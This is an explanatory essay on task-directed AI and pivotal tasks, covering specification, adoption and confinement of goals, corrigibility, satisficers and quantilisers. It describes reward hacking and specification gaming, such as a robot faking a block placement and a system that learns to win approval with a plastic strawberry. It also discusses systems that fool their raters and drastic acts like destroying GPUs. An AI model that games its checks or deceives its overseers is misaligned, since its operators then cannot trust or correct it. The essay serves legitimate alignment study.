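# Can an Advanced AI Be Given a Narrow, Safely Specified Goal for a Pivotal Task?

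## What does the question mean, and where did it come from?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Its most ambitious aim is a very capable system that fully shares human values, so that people could safely leave it to act on its own. Many researchers doubt that anyone will achieve this with the first very powerful systems. Some of them have proposed giving the first such system one limited job that would make the world much safer from later AI systems, and having it stop when the job is done. This could work only if people can specify the job safely, a system able to do the job would keep to it, and some job is both limited enough and important enough.

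The usual test case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He asks for an AI that puts two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cells but not the molecules, and then does nothing else. Nate Soares explains the purpose of each part in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Only a very capable system could copy a strawberry cell by cell. If the system makes strawberries rather than something else, its operators have shown that they can direct it. If it then does nothing else, it is probably corrigible, meaning it would let its operators correct, modify or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them.

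"Nothing else" cannot be meant literally, since any machine that moves a strawberry also warms the air. The sensible reading is that the system works with whatever people have put in the room and does not steer the world outside it. Even on that reading, a system with thoroughly good values might fail the test, because it would know of people it could save and would have little reason to stop once it had finished with the strawberry. The task therefore tests limited obedience rather than goodness.

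### The basic terms

A *decision function* is the rule by which a system ranks or accepts plans. It often combines a *utility function*, *U*, which gives every outcome a number, with a rule for using those numbers to choose a plan. For the strawberries, *U* might be 1 if the plate holds two matching strawberries at noon tomorrow, and 0 otherwise. A *maximiser* picks the plan *p* with the highest expected utility, E[*U* | *p*]. A *satisficer* accepts any plan that reaches a set threshold, say E[*U* | *p*] ≥ 0.95. With the same *U*, a satisficer may settle for the first laboratory procedure that works 96% of the time, while a maximiser would prefer any plan that works 96.1% of the time, whatever else it involves.

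A *task* is a goal that a system can fully meet in a bounded region of space, in bounded time and with bounded effort. "Grow strawberries" is not a task, but "two matching strawberries on this plate by noon" at least looks like one. The definition comes from Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote pages on alignment. Its page *Task-directed AGI* also requires that the system not value the result more and more highly as it spends more effort on it. A goal that has a natural stopping point in English may fail this condition, because the system's decision function may have no such stopping point.

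A *task AI* carries out limited orders from its users, one at a time. An *oracle*, which Arbital counts as a kind of task AI, only answers questions, perhaps from a restricted set. A *sovereign* pursues open-ended, long-term goals on its own judgement. The difference between a task AI and a sovereign depends on who works out what should happen in the long run, and has little to do with intelligence. A task AI's users work this out themselves and give it short-term tasks, but a sovereign works it out for itself, so its makers have to get its values right before they give up control.

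A *pivotal task* is one whose completion greatly and lastingly lowers the risk that some later AI causes a catastrophe. The more common term is "pivotal act", which Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines strictly because people are tempted to apply it to any work they already wanted to do. The page compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a disastrous one. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of drawing a red ace first from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal, because the game continues as before. The page also lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis as achievements that would not count, since neither would resolve the alignment problem.

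One proposed pivotal task is for an AI to scan the brains of some fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them about 27 years to work on alignment in a single day. Another is to prevent hostile superintelligences from arising anywhere, ideally only temporarily and with tolerable collateral damage. A cruder example, and the best known, is "burn all GPUs" (destroy the chips that AI systems run on), from Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky does not recommend this and offers it as a slight overestimate of how much power a real pivotal act would take. These tasks are so large in scale that a system able to do any of them could also do enormous harm.

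### Three things that "safe" can mean

The people who framed the problem set a low bar for safety. Soares calls a system safe if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and *AGI Ruin* uses nearly the same threshold. Neither requires proofs or perfect agreement with human values. But a limited task can go wrong in quite different places, and a single probability of disaster doesn't distinguish between them.

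*Specification* means stating the goal so that anything that satisfies the statement is acceptable. *Adoption* means the trained system is guided by that goal rather than another that fit its training equally well. *Confinement* means the system's powers and effects stay within what the task needs. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

Suppose the operators define success as a scanner reporting that two objects on the plate match cell for cell and consist of strawberry tissue. The system adopts exactly this goal, never acts beyond its bench, and delivers two identical lumps of strawberry leaf. It has taken on the goal it was given and stayed confined, but the goal was badly worded. Something like this has happened on a small scale. A reader's comment on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* relays an account from the roboticist Chelsea Finn, whose team showed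 a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to produce whatever it recognised as success. The robot held the block where it appeared on camera to be in the slot, though it was nowhere near. As the commenter remembered it, the team fixed this by also giving the robot information about the position of its joints.

A system may fail to adopt the intended goal even when its operators have worded it correctly. The same Arbital page describes a training set-up in which one person holds objects up to a camera and a second person, in a control room, presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. Both "get strawberries" and "get the person to press the button" fit every training example. If the system has learned the second goal, it may later offer a convincing plastic strawberry. It can do this with one robot arm and no access to anything else,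 so adoption can fail even while confinement holds.

The block and the plastic fruit look alike, but they differ in whether the result satisfies the stated goal. The robot's block passed the test its trainers had set up, while the plastic fruit does not satisfy "put a strawberry here". In practice the line can blur, because developers who train a system by reward may have no statement of the goal apart from the reward itself. If the button *is* the specification, then the plastic fruit is a specification failure too. The distinction is still useful because better wording won't fix a system that has learned a different goal. *AGI Ruin* argues more generally that training hard on an exact target does not by itself make that target the system's goal.

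Confinement can fail even if the goal is worded correctly and the system sincerely pursues it. Suppose the system makes two perfect strawberries using microscopic machines that build tissue cell by cell, and the machines keep copying themselves after the plate is full. Or suppose it takes over a few data centres to check its measurements. In either case, the operators get their strawberries along with a disaster that neither they nor the system intended.

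If someone could write "and do nothing else" exactly, a system that adopted the whole order would at least try to stay confined, so a complete specification might have prevented this. But writing that clause is a very different problem from writing the one about fruit. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* also separates them, treating how to convey "a strawberry, and not a plastic one" as one problem and how to stop the AI from mugging somebody for it as another. Confinement can also be improved without changing the goal, such as by giving the system less knowledge, hardware or time. It also limits the harm from other failures, since a wrong goal would waste an afternoon in a system with one arm and a bench but could be fatal in one that can build anything.

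### From genies to a halt

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished oracles, which answer questions, from genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next one, and from sovereigns, which act in the world on their own in pursuit of long-range aims. Between 2015 and 2017 Yudkowsky developed the idea of the genie in his Arbital pages, under the name "task-directed AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He argued that tasks might be easier to specify than the whole of human value, and broke the job of building a safe task AI into open research problems. He suggested that moving from a sovereign to a task AI might take the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". He also advised people to think about sovereigns first, because anyone who starts with tasks is likely to dismiss some problems too early.

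By the end of 2017, the idea was part of a detailed strategy. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that humanity would first need a stable period in which to think, which would require ending the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody might at any time build an AI that destroys everything. Ending that period would take some new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get it soon enough was to have task-directed AI systems carry out a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. Somebody would therefore have to build a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the abilities the job required. The builders would need a lead over their rivals, strong security and a detailed understanding of what every part of their system was doing, and they would have to favour understandable designs from early on.

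MIRI added a note to the post to clarify that developers should work as hard as they can on safety and also limit the system's abilities. Some readers had taken "minimal aligned" to mean "minimally aligned", as if a little safety work would be enough. The chain described how success would most probably come about, if it came at all, but other readers took it for MIRI's own plan for building the system. MIRI's research was aimed at the last link, choosing designs that people can understand and align. MIRI also said that no existing project met all the conditions.

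In 2019 Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, compared this hope with four other "success stories" for AI safety. He called it the "pivotal tool", an oracle or task AI that performs one pivotal but limited act and then waits for instructions. In another of the stories, a "sovereign singleton" takes over the world and runs it by human values. In a third, people use an "interim quality-of-life improver", a modest, fairly safe AI, while the major powers hold back anything stronger.

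| | Pivotal tool | Sovereign singleton | Interim quality-of-life improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low | High | Low |
| Difficulty of the safety problems | Medium | Very high | Low |
| Reliance on human safety | High | Low | Medium |
| Capability lead needed over rivals | High | High | None |
| Tolerates a loss of capability for safety's sake | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assumes strong global coordination | No | No | Yes |
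| Access limited to a few people | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ratings are Dai's own judgements. The pivotal tool's autonomy is low because people choose each of its actions. Its difficulty is only medium because nobody has to teach it the whole of human value. The drawback is the "high" in the third row. A tool does what its users order, so the outcome depends on their wisdom and restraint. Arbital calls this moral hazard and notes that people are tempted mainly while building a sovereign, but for as long as they use a task AI. One reader disputed the "high", arguing that careful developers would use the tool once, to remove the danger, and be done. That is a reason to think such people would probably not fail, but it does not reduce how much depends on them.

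The remaining rows describe the world in which the tool would have to work. Its makers need a large lead, because the tool has to act before any rival builds something comparable. The lead also lets them accept a slower or weaker system in exchange for safety, which they could not do in a close race. The plan does not require governments to agree on anything, and only a few people may use the tool. Some people who share the worry about AI dislike the plan because a small group with a decisive technological advantage would be acting on everyone's behalf. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* objects that merely being the kind of institution that intends such an act has bad effects, which might outweigh the act's benefits or prevent it from happening.

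MIRI itself moved away from the plan, though for different reasons. In 2022, *AGI Ruin* still held that somebody must carry out a pivotal act. It judged a limited, corrigible system a less hopeless route than a sovereign, but "still lethally unworkable" with existing methods. The following year, MIRI changed its strategy to raising the chance of an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood far more about it (MIRI, 2024). Its communications strategy aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI, 2024). According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments.

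After the change, MIRI still aimed to end the acute risk period. In the terms of Dai's table, it had moved from a story in which governments need not agree to one in which they must. MIRI argued that time was short and the odds of success were poor. It had not shown that a safe task AI is impossible, and Yudkowsky expressly denied believing that. *AGI Ruin* says that people could probably build even an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that turn out to work.

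## Why might one task be easier to specify than human values?

To hand the long-run future to a sovereign AI, its makers would have to convey everything that matters to people and how much each thing matters when they conflict. This may be impossible even in principle. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this argument to AI, reasoning that a utility function puts every outcome on a single scale, so if Berlin was right, no utility function represents human values completely. Someone who only wants an AI to put two strawberries on a plate doesn't need to settle whether human values can be fully specified.

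Arbital's page on task-directed AGI gives several reasons for preferring tasks. One is that "cure cancer", with the understanding that the patients survive and nothing else goes badly wrong, may be simpler to convey than a full account of what is good, though it is still hard. The other reasons concern what happens when the description is imperfect. The system can ask its users questions before and during the job. The job ends, so the system doesn't go on applying a slightly wrong idea of a strawberry to the rest of the universe. And a bounded job doesn't require as much power as possible, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could.

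These advantages aren't automatic. Asking helps only if the system notices that it is unsure, and one that is confidently wrong about strawberries won't ask. A small job also doesn't guarantee a weak system. Arbital claims only that developers could in principle limit a task AI to the power its job requires, if they can solve the safety problems involved.

A task's definition can also be stricter than necessary and still work. One of Arbital's open problems is to take some example burritos and draw a simple boundary around them that includes as little else as possible, so that whatever the system makes next is a burrito. Such a boundary would exclude many good burritos, which is fine for someone who wants one lunch. A similarly strict definition of a good future would be a poor one, because the good futures it excluded would be most of what people stood to gain.

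Even with these advantages, Yudkowsky thought building a safe task AI might still be "insanely difficult". In the comments under the same page, he gave a probability of over 50% that building a sovereign, and knowing that one has built it, is a lot harder than doing the same for a task AI. He also thought almost all the difficulty might lie in problems the two share, such as getting an AI to do anything at all that its makers specify. In that case, going from a task AI to a sovereign might add only 1% to the work.

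### Predicting what people would object to

Those comments are mostly a long argument between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was developing a rival approach using "act-based" agents, which can predict a user's short-term wishes. Yudkowsky's task AI gets its orders by asking instead, which Christiano thought added very little safety and had major drawbacks.

Christiano described a way to convert a task AI that is safe as long as people are involved into one that rarely consults them. Whenever the original would have consulted a person, the modified version does so only occasionally, and otherwise predicts the answer and acts as if it had received it. Christiano argued that this "pseudo-genie" can fail catastrophically only if the original would have failed too, or if it predicts wrongly. The original needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision. If making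 those decisions well requires help from other AI systems, which need people in turn, the human effort could grow exponentially.

He also doubted that a task AI could work without predictions. An instruction to make a burrito includes an unstated instruction to do no harm, and he saw little hope of specifying the latter without predicting what the user would consider harmful.

Yudkowsky thought the system could get round this by trying not to affect anything needlessly and by reporting any large effects it expected, so that its users could check them. It would avoid many effects nobody minds and ask many pointless questions, but it wouldn't need to be able to predict which effects people mind. For example, it could make a burrito without being able to predict what anyone would think of the long-term influence of AI burrito-making on society. Yudkowsky didn't think this was easy either. He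 warned that a naive version ends with the whole universe rearranged to minimise "impact", and researchers have since tried several formal definitions of impact to avoid such results.

Christiano replied that the predictions need not be good. An AI doesn't need a subtle theory of death to predict that a user won't order it to kill him. Most mistakes would lead to things the user didn't quite want, which is regrettable but very different from a clever system pursuing an alien goal. Daniel Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), written when he led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes Christiano's view that the right interpretation of human preferences sits in "a massive crater of 'good enough' behaviors". On this view, a system that starts anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating him,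 which eventually leads it to the right interpretation. Dewey found the idea promising partly because it does not require a system to imitate human judgement perfectly.

Yudkowsky objected that a powerful system searching for proposals its user would approve might find one that the user would approve by mistake and that would kill him, even though the system had predicted his approval correctly. He also asked Christiano to imagine ten barrels that a person can look into and the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, so the AI guesses red for the tenth, which holds white ones. The person sees an obvious blunder, but the guess was reasonable given the data. Human values might include similar cases that nothing seen so far settles. Another objection was that small errors could add up. If a user would raise some vital point in one round of orders out of a hundred, predicting silence is sensible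 in each round but disastrous over all of them.

Much of this depends on how the system uses its predictions, because the width of Christiano's crater matters less than whether anything in the system pushes it towards the rim. If the system predicts an order and carries it out, its errors will mostly be ordinary ones, and the crater seems plausibly wide. If it searches a huge range of plans for the one that scores best on predicted approval, it will tend to find plans that the prediction, or the person, is wrong about. Christiano accepted that something might go wrong if a system optimised its plans to look unobjectionable, but said that this should never happen in his design.

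By the end they nearly agreed about the pseudo-genie. Yudkowsky mostly accepted the argument, provided that "good" predictions meant accurate ones and that it made no difference that the person hadn't really lived through the earlier, simulated questions. But he didn't expect the early task AIs that people ought to build to predict anyone that well. One type he thought worth considering, the "behaviourist genie", would know a great deal about matter but would be designed to model human minds as little as possible.

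### Could human values have the shorter description?

In a 2022 comment on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, reversed the usual intuition that one task is easier to specify than human values. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had restated MIRI's 2017 strategy in the same comments, which was to pursue limited task AIs first and coherent extrapolated volition later. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal for a sovereign AI's goal, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through.

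Kosoy suspected that the second goal might be easier to specify. A person's values may be very complicated, but "the utility function of this agent" could still have a short mathematical definition, much as "the text of the book on that shelf" is a short phrase however long the book is. One might define it, for example, as the simplest function on which the agent's behaviour scores far better than random behaviour. The builders could then identify a person and leave the AI to work out what that person values. "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" offers no such shortcut, because the word "undesirable" brings in a large part of human values. The instruction looks simple only because people already know what it covers.

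Yudkowsky replied that nobody would need extrapolated volition if people had a utility function and knew what it was. The builders of a dangerously intelligent system would have to extract preferences about options no human has faced, using data they gathered while the system was still weak enough to be safe. They could not check the result against any measurement, because a powerful system can fool or disassemble the people who rate its answers. He thought this would be far harder than training a system to be corrigible.

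Kosoy proposed an answer to part of this. An AI could work out which programs the physical universe was running before the AI was switched on. Some of those programs would be agents with approximately defined utility functions, and taking a person apart later wouldn't change which programs had been running earlier. The AI would study the whole program rather than a list of the agent's past choices, so it would also have more information to apply to new situations. Kosoy granted that "running" and "agent" are hard to define, and claimed only that a formal theory could define them to a first approximation.

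Bensinger conceded that a task AI might not be easier to specify, but argued that whoever builds the first such systems may have only a year or two before somebody else builds a dangerous one. He thought a limited task might realistically be ready by then, but extrapolated volition would not. He also worried more about rushing extrapolated volition and getting it 95% right, because a system that is nearly right about what people want could cause great suffering. Kosoy gave the example of an AI that learns that people don't want to die and keeps them alive forever without any sensation. Kosoy thought such outcomes unlikely, but Bensinger replied that even a tiny chance was terrifying.

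The argument about time is reasonable, but it no longer shows that the task is simpler to specify than human values. It also depends on how much of the theory people work out early. Kosoy hoped that researchers would solve most of alignment in the abstract before anyone knew how to build AGI, which becomes less likely as time runs out.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, extended Kosoy's point about hidden values. Limiting a system's impact requires deciding which changes to the world count, and making it accept correction requires specifying which part of its environment it should accept correction from. Wentworth didn't think anyone could do either without supplying a good deal of information about human values. If the system has that information anyway, a narrow task isn't as much easier to specify as it seemed.

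Bensinger suggested controlling what the system thinks about. If it attended only to a particular few cubic feet of space, its builders might not have to define impact at all. Wentworth pointed out that a machine building advanced nanotechnology in a small cube, and ignoring everything outside, could still release enough waste heat to wreck its surroundings. Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening with a system as intelligent as physics allows, but he had in mind one only slightly better than the best human scientists, perhaps working in Antarctica, with people watching for toxic waste. At least the system would not have designed these by-products to escape notice. This may well be safer, but instead of describing harmless behaviour, the builders would have to know how to limit the system's intelligence and attention.

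### What it costs to agree on many objectives

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has put numbers on part of this question. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a conversation in which people and AI systems try to reach agreement about what is worth how much. The analysis uses five quantities:

- *M* is the number of objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty or privacy.
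- *N* is the number of agents, human and artificial.
- *D* is the number of different states of the world that an objective might have to distinguish.
- ε is the largest disagreement that still counts as agreement.
- δ is the tolerated chance of failure.

Each objective *f* gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents succeed if, for every objective and every pair of agents *i* and *k*, their expected scores end up close enough with high probability:

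Pr( |E*ᵢ*[*f*] − E*ₖ*[*f*]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, any method of reaching such agreement needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to *M* × *N*² × log(1/ε). This holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power who want to cooperate.

The proof in an earlier version, Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), rests on a simple case. Suppose a person and an AI each know a different number between 0 and 1, and their estimates of the sum must be within 0.01 of each other at least 90% of the time. Each message the person could send covers a window of numbers at most 0.02 wide, so covering 90% of the possibilities takes 45 windows, and picking one of them takes about 5.5 bits. In general, each pair of agents needs log₂((1 − δ)/2ε) bits for each objective, where ε is the allowed gap (0.01 here) and δ is the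 allowed chance of exceeding it (10% here).

Under this bound, five agents (ten pairs) with a thousand objectives would need only about 55,000 bits, or seven kilobytes, which is a few pages of plain text. The bound becomes prohibitively large only if the number of objectives grows enormously, for example because people need a separate objective for every state of the world. A hundred independent yes-or-no facts already give about 10³⁰ states. Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode "all human values" and that developers should agree on a small set. But the theorem shows only that some collections of objectives require as many bits as the bound gives, not that human values are one of them. People's values may overlap enough for a much shorter description to cover them.

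The results that involve *D* are more worrying for a narrow task. Nayebi shows that, for a broad class of methods in which each bit changes beliefs only gradually, the amount of communication needed also grows in proportion to *D*. Agents with limited computing power, who learn by sampling cases, have even more trouble with rare ones. If two agents differ only about something that happens once in a million cases, they may need around a million samples to find out. Nayebi therefore calls reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, unavoidable somewhere in any large enough space of states. Nayebi recommends concentrating checks on the states where failure would be dangerous.

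A narrow task reduces *M*, but whether it reduces *D* depends on the safety clause. "Two matching strawberries on this plate" depends only on the plate, but "and nothing else of consequence" depends on everything people might care about anywhere the system could reach. This is another form of Kosoy's objection. The task keeps its advantage only if the clause needs to mention just a few features of the world.

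Researchers disagree about how hard it is to specify even a task as familiar as programming. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary for a wider audience, Nayebi expects that a coding agent will need only a small set of values, since its users want working, documented code and not a solution to morality. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is far more pessimistic about the same example. It defines an outcome as the whole future stream of requests, data and test logs that the agent will see, so describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes. Any particular outcome is also very unlikely to be attainable, so the designers would have to list millions or billions of alternatives.

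That calculation assumes that you can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. The paper argues that letting the agent generalise across similar outcomes probably wouldn't solve the designers' problem. Yet people describe programming jobs to each other in a paragraph every day, and that is enough because the reader already knows most of what the writer left out.

A reader of Nayebi's summary similarly argued that if an AI has already learned most of human values from its training text, people only have to point it to what it knows. Nayebi answered that the lower bound still applies, because the training had to supply the information that makes a short pointer work. The reader agreed but noted that some bits are much easier to get than others, since 30 trillion tokens of text come to about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store.

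### What language models changed

MIRI's 2017 research agenda called it "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks" to write out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form. It compared this to writing a rule that recognises cats in pictures. Nobody can write such a rule, but a system can learn to recognise cats from examples, and it might learn intentions in the same way. So the argument that a task is easier to specify than human values doesn't depend on anyone writing a perfect definition of the task.

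In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that this learning had gone much better than MIRI expected. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, generally did what its users meant rather than what they typed, and gave reasonable answers when asked whether an outcome was good or bad. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to use a model's answers as an adequate "human value function", about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. He contrasted this with a talk in which Soares told the story of Mickey Mouse ordering an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, which ends with the broom flooding the room. Soares called the story fairly realistic for fictional AI, but Barnett did not expect AI systems of the near future to fail at tasks like filling the cauldron.

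Barnett was impressed that GPT-4 gave its judgements openly, in a form that people could use. Understanding alone wouldn't be enough for his purpose, since a system that understands human values might lie about them or keep quiet. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

According to Barnett, MIRI replies that the main problem was always getting an AI to care about what people want. On this view, a system clever enough to be dangerous would know this, but nothing about GPT-4 shows that such knowledge would guide a system's actions. Barnett quotes Soares as having long said that most of the alignment problem is "about pointing powerful cognition at anything at all". Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected this difficulty, but cites its earlier writing to show that it also expected trouble stating the goal. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to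 handle language so well so early.

The two sides are mostly talking about different failures. Barnett's evidence is about specifying a goal, and he seems right that ordinary intentions turned out to be much easier to convey than MIRI's examples suggested. MIRI's reply is about whether a model adopts the goal. Knowing the goal better doesn't settle that, since models sometimes act against principles they can state accurately. One reader also challenged Barnett on specification, arguing that a more powerful optimiser needs a more precise goal, so a standard that works for a chatbot might fail badly in a much stronger system. This is Yudkowsky's old worry about searching for approval, applied to a case where a language model gives the approval.

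The success of language models weakens the original argument from length for choosing a task over a sovereign, since a model trained on much of what people have written can fill in what a short order leaves out, whether the order is to copy a strawberry or to govern a society. It also supports Christiano's view that rough predictions of what people would object to are not so hard to get. But a task may still be easier to specify because the judgements it requires can be about nearby, familiar effects, which people have written a great deal about and mostly agree on. A sovereign would need judgements about futures nobody has described. The task's advantage is greatest for everyday jobs and shrinks for stranger ones, such as building living tissue cell by cell.

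Leading developers now rely on this kind of understanding for systems with very broad uses. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should act as it describes, whereas the previous version listed separate principles. It keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases, and when Claude's aims conflict, it generally gives priority to not undermining human oversight. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI sets firm boundaries, treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest evidence of what people want, and expects the model to use its judgement when instructions don't settle what to do.

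Both documents use ordinary language to ask for broad good judgement within a smaller set of fixed limits, rather than defining a narrow function for a system to maximise. The priority they give to human oversight is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from a task AI. A developer who gave such a model the strawberry job would probably not have to explain that it must not mug someone for the fruit, but would still have to make sure that it knows when the job is finished.

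## When is a goal actually bounded?

Soares told the story of Mickey Mouse's cauldron to show how an order can go wrong. It also shows that a machine may never finish a job whose end seems obvious to the person who ordered it. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* gives the enchanted broom a goal that looks about as limited as a goal can be. The broom's utility, *U*, is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full at 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. The goal concerns one cauldron at one moment, and no outcome can score higher than 1.

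### Why the broom keeps pouring

Suppose the broom is a maximiser. Because *U* is always 1 or 0, a plan's expected utility is the probability that the cauldron will be full enough at 1 pm. By noon the broom has filled the cauldron, its camera shows water near the brim, and the broom puts that probability at 99.9%. The other 0.1% covers a slow leak, a faulty camera, or a corrupted memory of having poured. More evidence can shrink this doubt but never remove it, because a careful reasoner doesn't give any fact about the world a probability of exactly 1, a principle statisticians call Cromwell's rule.

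Now suppose that each extra bucket removes half of the remaining doubt. After *n* extra buckets, the expected utility is 1 − 0.001/2ⁿ:

| Extra buckets | Expected utility | Gain from the last bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | |
| 1 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.99975 | 0.00025 |
| 3 | 0.999875 | 0.000125 |
| 10 | about 0.999999 | about 0.000001 |

The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, and *U* has no penalty for water on the floor, so the broom prefers a thousand extra buckets to 999. The halving is only an illustration, since any gain has the same effect. If more water stops helping, the broom can guard the cauldron, install a second camera, or enchant more brooms in case it breaks down. Even though the utility is capped, the broom's effort is limited only by what it can do before 1 pm.

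One could try penalising the broom for effort. If each bucket carries a penalty of 0.0001, the fourth extra bucket gains only 0.0000625, so the broom stops after three. But this penalises only buckets, so the broom could still divert a river through the workshop without penalty. The builders would have to penalise every kind of effort, and a maximiser would search for any kind they had left out. Arbital raises a similar concern about impact penalties, since a system that drives its impact as low as possible is still trying as hard as it can.

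### Settling for good enough

For a satisficer that accepts any plan with E[*U* | *p*] ≥ 0.95, there is no endless series of plans that each take more effort and rank higher than the last. Filling the cauldron once already scores 0.999, and under this rule a plan that adds an extra bucket is no better. Arbital tentatively concludes that the goal is now a task.

However, flooding the workshop also satisfies the rule, since it fills the cauldron with a probability well over 0.95. So does a plan that fills the cauldron and destroys the world at 1:05. A satisficer has no reason to prefer or avoid these plans, so it carries out whichever acceptable plan its search finds first. If Mickey raises the threshold to 0.99999 to be safe, filling the cauldron once is no longer enough, and the broom has to look for plans with guards and spare brooms.

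A satisficer might also build a maximiser, or rewrite itself as one, since a maximiser would almost certainly get the cauldron filled. In Arbital's terms, a satisficer is not "reflectively stable", meaning that its decision rule gives it no reason to keep that rule when it changes itself or builds other agents. If the broom built a maximiser, it would put in little effort itself, but the maximiser would flood the workshop.

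The helper might even be part of the broom. Suppose the main program stops at 95%, but a routine inside it tries to use memory as efficiently as possible, or to measure the water level as accurately as possible. Either goal is open-ended, and a capable enough routine could pursue it long after the cauldron was full. The builders therefore have to know what every part of the system is optimising, as well as what the whole system is for.

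*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) replaces the minimum with a target range, called an "aspiration set", which can cover several quantities at once. The agent looks for policies whose expected result falls inside the range, then chooses among them using safety and performance criteria. If the target is to use 90 to 100 litres of water, flooding the workshop would use too much. But a plan that uses nothing half the time and 190 litres the other half averages 95 litres, so the safety and performance criteria have to rule it out. The range also limits only the quantities that the designers thought to include.

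### Choosing at random from trusted plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design that limits harm without anyone having to specify the harm. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, her *quantiliser* starts from a trusted distribution over plans, such as everything a person might do in the situation, weighted by how likely the person is to do it. It ranks these plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*. With *q* = 1 it imitates the person, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser restricted to plans the person might conceivably follow.

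Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* under the trusted distribution, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. Plans below the cut-off get *Q*(*a*) = 0. The plans above it have a total probability of *q* under *D*, so the quantiliser divides each one's probability by *q* to make the total 1. (A plan that straddles the cut-off gets somewhat less.) For every plan, then, *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*. If *h*(*a*) is the harm that plan *a* does, and harm is never negative, it follows that

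E*Q*[*h*] = Σ *Q*(*a*) *h*(*a*) ≤ Σ *D*(*a*) *h*(*a*)/*q* = E*D*[*h*]/*q*

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. If one in 10,000 of the ways a person might fill a cauldron floods the workshop, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 has at most a one in 1,000 chance of flooding it, even if every flood ranks in the top tenth. With *q* = 0.01 the limit is one in 100. With *q* = 0.0001 the limit is 1, which rules nothing out, because the top fraction might consist entirely of floods.

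The same bound gives some protection against a quantiliser building dangerous agents to help it. People hardly ever fill a cauldron by building a maximiser, so a quantiliser with a moderate *q* will hardly ever do so either. MIRI counts this as an advantage over satisficing. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that if a quantiliser does build an agent, it has no special reason to make that agent a quantiliser too.

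Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when the guarantee holds. Carey splits a plan's true value into the score the designers wrote down and everything they left out. If the omitted part has an upper limit, and the designers know only that trusted plans do acceptably on it on average, quantilisers give the best possible guarantee. Without an upper limit, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the trusted people flood the workshop half the time, but the rest of the time they leave it so much cleaner that the average is acceptable. If the floods score higher, the quantiliser will choose only floods. When the omitted part can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation still has a guarantee.

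Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, training them on recordings of people. In the first, the goal was to drive a car out of a valley quickly, but the score rewarded being far to the right. In the second, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player could earn points in an unintended way by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, exploited the score in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better on the true goal. But the quantilisers rarely beat simple imitation. One with *q* = 0.01 clearly did so with the hopping robot, but in the other two tasks they did somewhat worse. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball. The experiments therefore support quantilising as a way to avoid the worst results of maximising,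 but give little evidence that it achieves much more than copying people.

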